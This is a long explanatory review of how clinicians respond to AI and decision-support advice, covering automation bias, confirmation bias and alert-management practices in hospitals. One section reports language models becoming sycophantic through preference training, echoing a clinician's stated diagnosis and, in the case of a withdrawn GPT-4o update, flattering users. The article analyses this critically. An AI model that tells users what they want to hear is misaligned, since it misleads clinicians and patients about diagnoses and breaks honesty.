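The novices often favored the AI. One was no longer sure of her diagnosis and said that "if in doubt, I would trust the AI." Another saw clear signs of COPD, read that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both the signs and the AI's advice. One rejected the advice, supposing that the AI had put too much weight on a single measurement. She was right to reject it, but the same reasoning would have let her dismiss good advice.

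Other novices followed the AI without experiencing any contradiction, because they read its advice first and then interpreted the scan based on it. Their errors would not be included in a count of how often physicians change their minds.

Novices would still benefit from a good enough system. If the system is right in a share *s* of cases, their expected accuracy is

0.90*s* + 0.55(1 − *s*)

which is about 87% for a system that is right 90% of the time. It exceeds their unaided 77% whenever the system is right in more than about 61% of cases. The calculation assumes that people respond to wrong advice in the same way however rare it is. They may become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, and then the benefit would be smaller.

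### One habit, two kinds of error

A clinician who accepts advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong can both discount good advice and follow bad advice. Suppose a physician disagrees with a system 100 times. The system is right in 75 of those cases and she is right in the other 25, and she accepts its advice 45% of the time in both groups. She corrects about 34 of her errors, keeps 41 and gives up 11 correct diagnoses. A researcher who looks only at the 41 uncorrected errors will report that physicians discount advice, and one who looks only at the 11 abandoned diagnoses will report automation bias.

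Dermatologists come close to this pattern. In the two German melanoma studies described earlier, physicians switched only somewhat more often when the system was right than when it was wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists switched much less often but were no better at judging when to switch. They had 223 dermatologists rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the lesions.

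Dermatologists who were right gave up their correct answer in 14% of cases where the AI was wrong (82 of 569). They switched to the correct answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the AI would have brought it to 79%.

The scoring slightly understates how much the dermatologists followed the AI's advice. An answer for a malignant lesion counted as correct only if it was above 60, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after seeing an AI rating of 80 had gone halfway toward the advice but was still marked wrong. Even so, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, meaning that dermatologists moved on average about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating.

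Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct judgments. More experienced dermatologists tended to trust it less. They accepted less of its correct advice and kept more of their own correct judgments, though each extra year of experience made very little difference. Trust and experience seem to have more effect on how often clinicians defer to the AI than on how well they choose when to defer.

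Clinicians sometimes trust wrong advice more often than they distrust correct advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians using one language model trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in 5. It remains unexplained why clinicians defer so often in some settings and so rarely in others.

### Confidence and expertise

One explanation is that people follow a machine when they trust it more than themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* traces this idea to a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. The idea fits Dreiseitl and Binder's finding that dermatologists were less likely to change a diagnosis they were confident in. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, the physicians who favored the AI reported the lowest confidence. But they reported it after deciding, so the conflict may have caused their low confidence.

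This evidence is correlational, because none of these researchers raised or lowered clinicians' confidence to see whether they would respond differently to the same advice. Küper and colleagues tested a narrower idea, that trust in the AI would matter less for dermatologists who were sure of their first judgment, and found no evidence for it.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists of varying experience rate mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

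Expertise therefore offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. It may also make clinicians more likely to reject correct advice. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, the 12 experienced radiologists ignored contradictory advice more often than novices did, even when it was correct. They were not significantly more accurate than the novices with either correct or incorrect advice, though a group of 12 is too small to rule out a real advantage.

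### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians followed wrong advice most often in experiments that showed them the advice along with the image, such as those by Gaube and by Dratsch. Küper's dermatologists had to give their own rating first, and they hardly changed it after seeing the advice. Perhaps clinicians defend a judgment once they have committed to it but adopt someone else's if they haven't yet formed their own.

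The comparison between studies is not very convincing, because the tasks and participants also differed. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study could also see their first answers, and they still often changed them to match the system's when it was wrong.

In one direct test of this explanation, Jussupow and colleagues repeated their experiment with 21 novices who saw the advice only after examining the scan and the measurements. More of them ignored the AI than in the first group, and fewer built their diagnosis around it from the start. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the first group's, whether the advice was correct or wrong.

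Bihorac describes two other tests. In a trial with 70 US physicians, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did change the AI's advice, because an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses often repeated all of them. In the other test, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that gradually became less reliable. Giving their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

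These results mainly concern accuracy, so they do not refute the explanation. If committing first makes physicians reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, the benefits and losses may cancel out. That would fit what Jussupow and colleagues observed, but their second group was small and they did not assign novices to the two groups at random.

### How easily clinicians can check the advice

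Clinicians may also follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the clearest experiment on effort, a randomized study in which 2,784 non-clinicians reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The study tested the effort of correcting an error, which is not quite the same as the effort of finding one.

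The evidence among physicians is more indirect. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging on X-rays where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. The breast screening results may also fit, because a reader can check a false mark by looking at one spot but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked cancer.

Explaining the AI's reasoning did not clearly help clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, though it should have if difficulty of checking were the main cause. Half of the clinicians saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used. The maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice. Accuracy with the biased models was only 2.3 percentage points higher with the maps than without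 them, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with a simulated AI. For some physicians, the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, and for others it showed similar images from past patients. When the advice was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with the box and 85.3% with the past images. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with the past images. Physicians also accepted advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right.

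### When the disagreement goes on record

A clinician may follow advice she doubts because someone could later see that she rejected it. In one experiment, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. Later they received results from a sham AI that was wrong about 12 patients. In one session, the experimenter said the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted.

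| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers not followed up, when the AI wrongly said "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary follow-up, when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The radiologists agreed with the AI's wrong results somewhat more often when they expected those results to appear in the patient's file, though only the difference in unnecessary follow-up was statistically significant. They may have worried about being blamed or sued if they contradicted the AI and turned out to be wrong.

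Dratsch, by contrast, told ITN (2023) that making clinicians feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Both ideas could be right, because a radiologist who expects to be held accountable for the patient's outcome has a reason to check the advice, while one who expects to be held accountable for departing from the AI has a reason to agree with it.

The experiment is weak evidence for either effect. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the unnecessary follow-up figures come from 40 readings per session, and a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. The participants also knew that no real patient or court case depended on their answers. Even when they believed that the AI's results would be deleted, they made far more errors than they had without the AI, so fear of having its results on record can explain only a small part of why they followed it.

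## Whether clinicians prefer advice that matches their own view

When advice matches their own view, clinicians may accept it, trust its source more, rate the advice as better, or feel more confident in their own decision. Researchers often call any of these responses confirmation bias, but one can occur without the others. A radiologist who learns that the software also found no tumor may feel surer of her reading without thinking any better of the software. Another radiologist may value a program because it sometimes contradicts her.

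Acceptance is the weakest evidence that clinicians prefer advice that matches their own view, because a clinician who ignores a system completely will still appear to accept every recommendation that matches her plan and reject every one that doesn't.

### Trust and acceptance

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. The participants read case descriptions and received recommendations from a mock AI system. They were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

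*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) measured acceptance as a stated intention, with participants reporting how likely they were to accept the AI's recommendation. People who call advice unacceptable on a questionnaire may still give it some weight in a real decision, much as Gaube and colleagues' radiologists relied on AI advice despite rating it lower.

A similar experiment outside medicine better shows the size of the effect. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI recommended one of two locations. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which location police would normally favor. For example, cash machine robbers usually escape by highway, so the location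 near the highway counted as the one that matched police judgment.

The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 for recommendations that matched their own judgment and 4.9 for those that contradicted it, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Even the contradictory recommendations scored well above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

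The effect on the officers' choices may have been smaller still. Selten and colleagues tested whether officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but not whether officers were more likely to follow one that matched their own view. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. At that rate, a 0.38-point difference in trust would change the share of officers who follow a recommendation by about two percentage points. A match could also affect choices in other ways, most obviously because an officer who already favors a location will go there whatever the AI recommends.

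One of the five questions behind the trust score was whether the AI had given a correct recommendation, so the score also partly measured how people rated the advice. An officer who thinks the highway is the right place to wait will doubt that a recommendation to go elsewhere is correct. Neither experiment separately measured whether people thought matching advice was better. Most of the evidence on that comes from people rating language models' answers.

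### Confidence after seeing a match

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) expected advice to make doctors less sure of themselves. Earlier experiments had found that family doctors diagnosed patients more accurately when they saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation. The researchers thought such a list might work by reminding doctors of alternatives to their first idea.

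In the first experiment, 194 family doctors in England diagnosed two written cases, one with a list. They gave an initial diagnosis, rated their certainty from 0 to 10, and then received further information that was somewhat ambiguous. Certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and by 0.72 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154).

The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12 diagnoses, which usually included the doctor's own. The doctors could then ask for up to seven more findings designed to be neutral, such as a normal heart tracing, and rate how strongly each one supported their diagnosis. They rated the findings as more supportive when they had seen the list (5.82 out of 10, versus 5.46 without it). This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but their certainty rose by almost the same amount with the list as without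 it. Every doctor saw the case with the list second, so order could also explain the higher ratings.

Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that doctors were using the list to check that their own diagnosis was on it, so they recruited new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. The comparison below includes only doctors whose first diagnosis was the most likely one.

| | No list | List with the doctor's diagnosis | List without it |
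|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in certainty (0 to 10 scale) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Support seen in neutral findings (0 to 10 scale) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| Doctors who changed their diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

All three differences between the two lists were in the suspected direction, but only one was statistically significant. Doctors were about half as likely to change their diagnosis if it was on the list (p = 0.018). The larger rise in certainty (p = 0.119) and the higher ratings of neutral findings could be due to chance.

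Doctors given the list without their own diagnosis did no better than those given no list, so the alternatives alone don't seem to have prompted them to change their minds. Seeing their own diagnosis may have discouraged doctors from reconsidering, but the evidence for this is limited because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning doctors at random. The second experiment compared the same doctors with and without a list. Across all responses, they changed their diagnosis 15% of the time with the list and 19% without it, which was not a significant difference.

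The doctors' certainty before they saw any list was a much more reliable predictor of whether they changed their diagnosis. In the second experiment, the odds of a change were about one third lower for each extra point of initial certainty.

### When the system repeats the clinician's mistake

Agreement is most harmful when the clinician and the AI are both wrong, because nothing prompts the clinician to look again. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term they take from Rosenbacke's study of medical professionals who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any of the physicians in that study revised a wrong judgment after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. This shows that shared errors can be common, but not that the AI's agreement caused them, since physicians who receive no advice also tend to keep their wrong judgments.

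Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure the effect of agreement itself. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists saw the same images with estimates from a real image-analysis program, which was quite accurate on about half of the images.

The researchers then looked at final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points. The program's estimate was within 15 points of the specialist's first estimate and wrong in the same direction in 78 of these cases, and further away in another 139. In a statistical model, the program's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the specialist's first estimate a weight of 0.25 when the two were close, compared with 0.43 and 0.47 when they were far apart. A simpler measure, close to the weight of advice, showed a much smaller difference between the two groups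 (0.55 and 0.49).

The choice of cases probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose a specialist estimates 70%, the program correctly estimates 40%, and she moves to 42%. She has given distant advice a lot of weight, but the analysis excludes her because her final estimate is nearly right, while it includes a specialist whose final estimate is 65%. This makes specialists look more resistant to distant advice than they were.

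The specialists' confidence averaged 3.87 out of 5 when the program's estimate was close to their own and 3.24 when it was not. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and they compared final confidence rather than the change in confidence. The specialists and the program probably agreed more often on easy images, where the specialists would have been confident anyway.

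### What radiologists value at work

Clinicians in ordinary practice welcome agreement. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists read each image before opening the AI's result. One chest radiologist looking for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) said that it "puts a big smile on my face" when the AI found none. Another felt "very comfortable" reporting a clear scan once the AI had found nothing either.

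These remarks are about relief and confidence rather than the quality of the advice. Some of the relief may also have been about workload, since the radiologist could finish the report if the AI agreed but otherwise had to decide whether to recheck the scan.

In all three departments, the tools usually disagreed with the radiologists. The chest radiologists were still very fond of theirs, so agreement alone doesn't explain whether radiologists liked a tool. They zoomed in on the areas it had marked, compared them with older scans and regularly changed their minds. One called the tool "mission-critical." When it failed to load one afternoon, another radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the case aside while she waited. She explained that the tool occasionally found something real that she had overlooked.

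The breast radiologists faced just as much disagreement and mostly dismissed it. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each case, and the AI kept marking harmless spots they had already considered. Some conceded that the AI was better at detecting tiny calcium deposits, but most thought checking its marks was a waste of time.

The pediatric radiologists, who estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays, began with high hopes for their AI. The AI roughly agreed with them in about a third of cases. In the rest, they could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, which rarely changed their opinion. They were also puzzled that the AI gave ages in years and months when their textbook had one picture per year of age.

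The radiologists' opinion of a tool therefore seems to have depended less on how often it agreed with them than on whether it found things they had missed and whether they could check its results. The departments also differed in their tools, diseases and workloads, so observation alone cannot separate these causes. Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked the long-term patient outcomes that would show which radiologists were right to accept a tool's results.

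Individual radiologists can also react differently to the same tool. Researchers interviewed 14 radiologists at a German university hospital that had used an AI system for assessing strokes for almost two years. All 14 brought up occasions when the system had agreed with them without being asked. The researchers sorted them into three patterns of use, which were related to how much the radiologists believed in their own diagnostic ability:

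| Pattern | When the system agrees | When the system disagrees | Belief in own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifying (uses the system more and more) | Feels more confident | Rechecks both the scan and the system's result | Low to medium |
| Deflecting (recommends it to less experienced colleagues) | Takes it as a sign that the system works | Rejects the result quickly | Medium to high |
| Abandoning (barely uses it) | Pays little attention | Sees another error by the system | High |

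The radiologists who most welcomed the system's agreement also took its disagreement most seriously, so enjoying confirmation did not mean they were closed to correction. Those who had given up on the system did not want its agreement either, because they felt sure enough without it. These patterns may not be typical, since they come from only 14 people at one hospital, and we cannot tell from the interviews who made better decisions.

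Clinicians who welcome agreement can become careless. One junior radiologist said that if he saw nothing critical and the system gave a normal score, he went over the images quickly instead of studying every detail. Yet studies had put the system's sensitivity at around 50%, so it missed about half of what it should have found, and its specificity at 90% to 95%. If a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of a stroke, an independent negative result from such a system should lower that only to about 6%.

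Clinicians may also welcome advice that neither confirms nor contradicts their own view. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while planning treatment for intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 chose them. Of the six physicians who had no AI, one considered them. One physician said he might not have thought of diuretics himself, because he tended to watch and wait.

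The physicians valued information that added to what they already knew. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that clinicians often complain about warnings for patients they already know to be in danger. Such a warning matches the clinician's judgment but is still a nuisance, because she didn't ask for it and learns nothing from it.

### Whether the preference is a bias

Health Education England defines confirmation bias as accepting AI output uncritically because it fits the clinician's intuition, possibly despite evidence that the AI is unreliable in that case. By this definition, a clinician who trusts a system more after it agrees with her is not necessarily biased. Her own judgment is usually somewhat reliable, so a system that reaches the same answer is more likely to be reliable too.

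Take again the clinician who is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. She has a new system that is right in either 90% or 60% of cases, and she considers both equally likely. With independent errors, as calculated earlier, she will disagree with the better system in 26 of 100 cases and with the worse one in 44, so she will agree with them in 74 and 56. After a single agreement, the chance that she has the better system is therefore

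74 / (74 + 56) = 57%

and after a single disagreement it is

26 / (26 + 44) = 37%

One case should change her opinion only modestly, but five agreements in a row would raise the chance to 80%. Agreement should also make her more confident in her diagnosis, which has an 80% chance of being right before she sees the advice and a 92% chance if the system agrees.

The strength of this inference depends on how good the clinician is:

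| Clinician's accuracy | Chance of the better system after one agreement | After one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% |
| 95% | 59% | 25% |

An expert should lose more trust in a system that contradicts her than a beginner should, because the expert is more likely to be right. The skepticism that Bashkirova and Krpan found among people who claimed more expertise could therefore be sensible, if those people really were more accurate. But a clinician who believes she is right 95% of the time when she is right only 60% of the time will distrust systems that disagree with her much more than she should. Studies cited by Kourtidis and colleagues found that physicians' confidence often does not match their accuracy.

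Judging a system by whether it agrees with the clinician's own view is a substitute for judging it by its results. Clinicians who later learn the true diagnoses can count how often the system was right. Radiologists often don't learn them, so their own opinion may be the only standard they have.

None of the experiments on trust shows that people gave agreement too much credit, because the researchers did not work out how much it deserved. There is better evidence of bias in how people handle other information. The family doctors who saw more support for their diagnosis in neutral findings may be one example. In another experiment, 131 professionals with an average of 21 years' experience ranked possible diagnoses and then chose what to find out next. Over three rounds, they chose information that would confirm their leading diagnosis, rather than count against it, 90%, 84% and 77% of the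 time.

### When agreement is misleading

Agreement is weaker evidence of a system's accuracy when the system shares the clinician's errors, which can happen when developers train it on clinicians' own diagnoses. For example, if a clinician is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, a system that has learned to copy her perfectly will be wrong in the same 20 and agree with her every time. An independent system that is right in 90 cases will agree with her in only 74. If she chooses by agreement, she will pick the less accurate system, which can never correct her.

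People seem to prefer systems that share their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate one that made unfamiliar errors. Radiologists may also give too much weight to an AI's agreement with them about a particular patient. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. A radiologist who does this will be too reassured when the same misleading shadow has influenced both her and the AI.

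A doctor who finds their first idea in a long list of suggestions gains almost no evidence that it is right. A list of 12 plausible causes of chest pain, for example, is likely to include that idea even if it is wrong. The doctor would learn more if the system had to name a single diagnosis.

Agreement is least informative when the system is given the clinician's view before it answers. The image-reading systems in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had no access to the radiologist's opinion, so their agreement was at least some evidence that the radiologist was right. A clinical assistant often receives the clinician's opinion as part of the question. If a clinician is right 80% of the time and the assistant always repeats her diagnosis, her chance of being right is still 80% after it agrees.

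Partial copying can even reverse the inference, making agreement evidence for the weaker system. Suppose that the 90% system ignores the clinician's opinion, while the 60% system repeats it in half of all cases and otherwise answers independently. The weaker system then agrees with her in 78 cases out of 100, and the better one in 74. If she starts with a 50% chance of having the better system, one agreement lowers that chance to 49%, and one disagreement raises it to 54%. Copying also raises the weaker system's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but only because the system repeats her own answers.

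Clinicians' own input can bring a program's advice into line with their view, as some clinicians' answers to the program did in Johnson and colleagues' chest pain study. With a language model, a sentence stating their opinion may be enough. When researchers tested several models on written patient cases, adding the referring clinician's opinion to the note made the models' answers match physician-validated answers less often. The effect was consistent across models and wordings, and it was statistically significant for answers about how urgent the case was.

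## How ratings and acceptance rates can reward agreement

Developers and hospitals change their software based on how people react to its advice. A developer can train a language model to write the kind of answer that people rate highly. A hospital can switch off the alerts that prescribers usually override. Both practices remove bad advice, but they will also remove some good advice if people dislike good advice that contradicts them.

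### How ratings train a model

Preference-based training usually starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People can't judge every answer the model will ever write, so the developer uses a large number of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores, *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*):

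P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)]))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. If two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and people pick the agreeing one in 65 of 100 comparisons, the reward model will score it higher by the natural logarithm of 65/35, or about 0.62.

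The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score well. A model trained only for high scores may drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior:

objective = average score − β × departure from the original model

The departure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. With this penalty, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

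A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the original model agreed with users half the time and β is 0.2, the gap of 0.62 makes the odds of agreement exp(0.62/0.2), or about 22 to 1. The model would agree 96% of the time, even though raters preferred agreement in only 65% of comparisons.

Real training usually stops before it reaches this extreme, and the reward model also scores other qualities. If a correct answer earned one extra point, a correct answer that disagreed would outscore a wrong answer that agreed, because the extra point is larger than the 0.62 bonus for agreement. The bonus would matter most when raters could not tell which answer was correct, which may often be the case in medicine because the true diagnosis can take weeks to emerge.

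### A less accurate assistant with better ratings

In an invented example, a clinician diagnoses 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 800. Assistant A is right in 900, and its errors are independent of hers. Assistant B always gives her answer. She approves 95% of the answers that agree with her and 50% of those that contradict her.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
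| Correct answers | 900 | 800 |
| Answers that agree with the clinician | 740 | 1,000 |
| Answers that contradict her | 260 | 0 |
| Approved answers that agree | 703 | 950 |
| Approved answers that contradict | 130 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 83% | 95% |

A developer who chose between the assistants by approval rate would pick B, although it is less accurate.

B would have the higher approval rate even if the clinician judged all of A's contradictions correctly. Of those 260 contradictions, 180 are correct. If she accepted the 180 and rejected the other 80, A's approval rate would rise only to 88%. B's would stay at 95%, because she makes the same mistakes as B and doesn't notice them.

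Learning the outcomes would help more. If the clinician rated every answer after learning the true diagnosis, and approved only correct ones, A would score 90% and B 80%. A would overtake B only once she learned the outcome in about 54% of cases.

### What people outside medicine prefer

The best-known early evidence that people reward agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analyzed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also sometimes preferred a convincing answer that endorsed a mistake to a correct one. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, describe sycophancy as a byproduct of reward models that have difficulty distinguishing correct answers from ones that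 merely look correct.

In a 2026 *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference among people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated answers higher when the chatbot took their side, and were more willing to use it again. A physician who asks about a dose has more reason to want a correction, because she may soon see the consequences of a mistake, while no laboratory result could prove someone wrong about a quarrel.

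User ratings may have made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after trials with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may not have been the main cause.

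### When hospitals manage alerts by acceptance rate

A conventional drug alert can't learn to agree with the prescriber, but the hospital can stop showing it. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* advises hospitals to track override rates, collect users' feedback and keep reviewing alerts that clinicians frequently override. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed a fifth of its rule-based alerts in 2020 and eliminated or altered some of them. According to the center, clinicians then saw 71,227 fewer interruptive alerts per week, a 15% reduction. Since most overrides are appropriate, many of these alerts were probably not worth showing.

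A rising acceptance rate does not show that such a change worked. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes what happened when Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off a whole class of interaction alerts in January 2014 and kept only the severe ones. The main aim was to raise the acceptance rate of the interaction alerts that remained. The study compared the five months before the change with the five months after it, looking separately at orders that had produced a single alert:

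| Orders with a single interaction alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, while the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. The rate could have changed this much without anyone behaving differently, as with the pharmacists whose override rate fell after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The Baltimore hospital could not check this because it could not separate severe alerts from the others in the earlier data.

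The hospital had also hoped that prescribers would pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Nobody assessed whether the missing interaction alerts had mattered to patients. Some were surely irrelevant, and prescribers may have placed some of the dropped orders again later.

Clinicians disagree about which alerts can safely be turned off. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed 18 physicians and six pharmacists at a Dutch hospital 24 drug interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of all interaction alert overrides. At most 13 of the 24 clinicians agreed that the hospital could safely turn off any one alert. More of them wanted to turn off the alerts that prescribers overrode most often. But some of their reasons for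 turning an alert off, such as already knowing about the interaction, may not hold for a colleague in another specialty.

A rule that removed alerts just because clinicians often overrode them would also have removed some of the most valuable ones, such as the warnings about previously blocked drug combinations in the study by Edrees and colleagues.

The Mayo Clinic used override counts only to decide which alerts to examine. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that, excluding alerts about drug interactions and allergies, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 specialists then discussed why people overrode them. One alert was meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but they took no action 98% of the 141,431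 times it appeared. The panel traced the problem to the alert's design. Diagnoses such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list triggered it, regardless of the reason for admission, and it gave nurses no way to act on it directly. An alert with these faults needs repair, but a hospital cannot tell from the override rate alone whether to repair an alert or delete it.

Some hospitals make little use of acceptance rates. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said that their information systems department counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, whether or not clinicians accepted it or found it helpful. The hospital rarely changed or retired old alerts, although staff acknowledged that it had too many, so ignoring clinicians' reactions has drawbacks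 too.

### Hiding alerts that clinicians would probably ignore

A hospital can also train a model to predict which alerts a particular clinician will ignore, and then hide those alerts. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) built such a filter for shingles vaccination reminders at NYU Langone Health, described in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*. Clinicians had ordered the vaccine after about 5% of the reminders. The researchers trained the model on more than two years of records, using patients' characteristics and how often each clinician had responded before. Every day the model ranked the next day's reminders by how likely the clinician was to respond, and the system hid those below a threshold meant to remove about half.

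In a six-week pilot, the researchers turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks. It hid 43.7% of the potential reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines per week with the filter on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over those six weeks, the filter spared clinicians thousands of reminders with little or no apparent drop in vaccine orders.

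But the model predicted whether a clinician would respond, not whether the patient needed the vaccine. Before the pilot, clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. A clinician who ignores most reminders tends to see fewer of them, even if her patients need the vaccine as much as anyone else's. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how a clinician would have responded to a hidden alert. If she becomes more interested in vaccination, the model's predictions may not reflect the change unless the hospital sometimes shows her the reminders anyway, as it did in the weeks when the filter was off.

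Hiding alerts that a physician is likely to reject is risky when they warn of possible prescribing errors. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese teaching hospital to predict whether physicians would accept alerts about drugs and diagnoses. The model's inputs included the physician's identity. The researchers suggested showing an alert normally if the model predicted that the physician would accept it, and otherwise hiding it or displaying it without interrupting the physician. Two physicians who wrote the same prescription could then get different warnings, and the one who had overridden more alerts would tend to get fewer.

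Their best model correctly identified 87% of the alerts that physicians had accepted. Used as a filter, it would have hidden or softened the other 13%, which physicians had also accepted. The researchers proposed sending each physician a weekly email about all the alerts, including hidden ones, but a patient might already have taken the drug before the email arrived.

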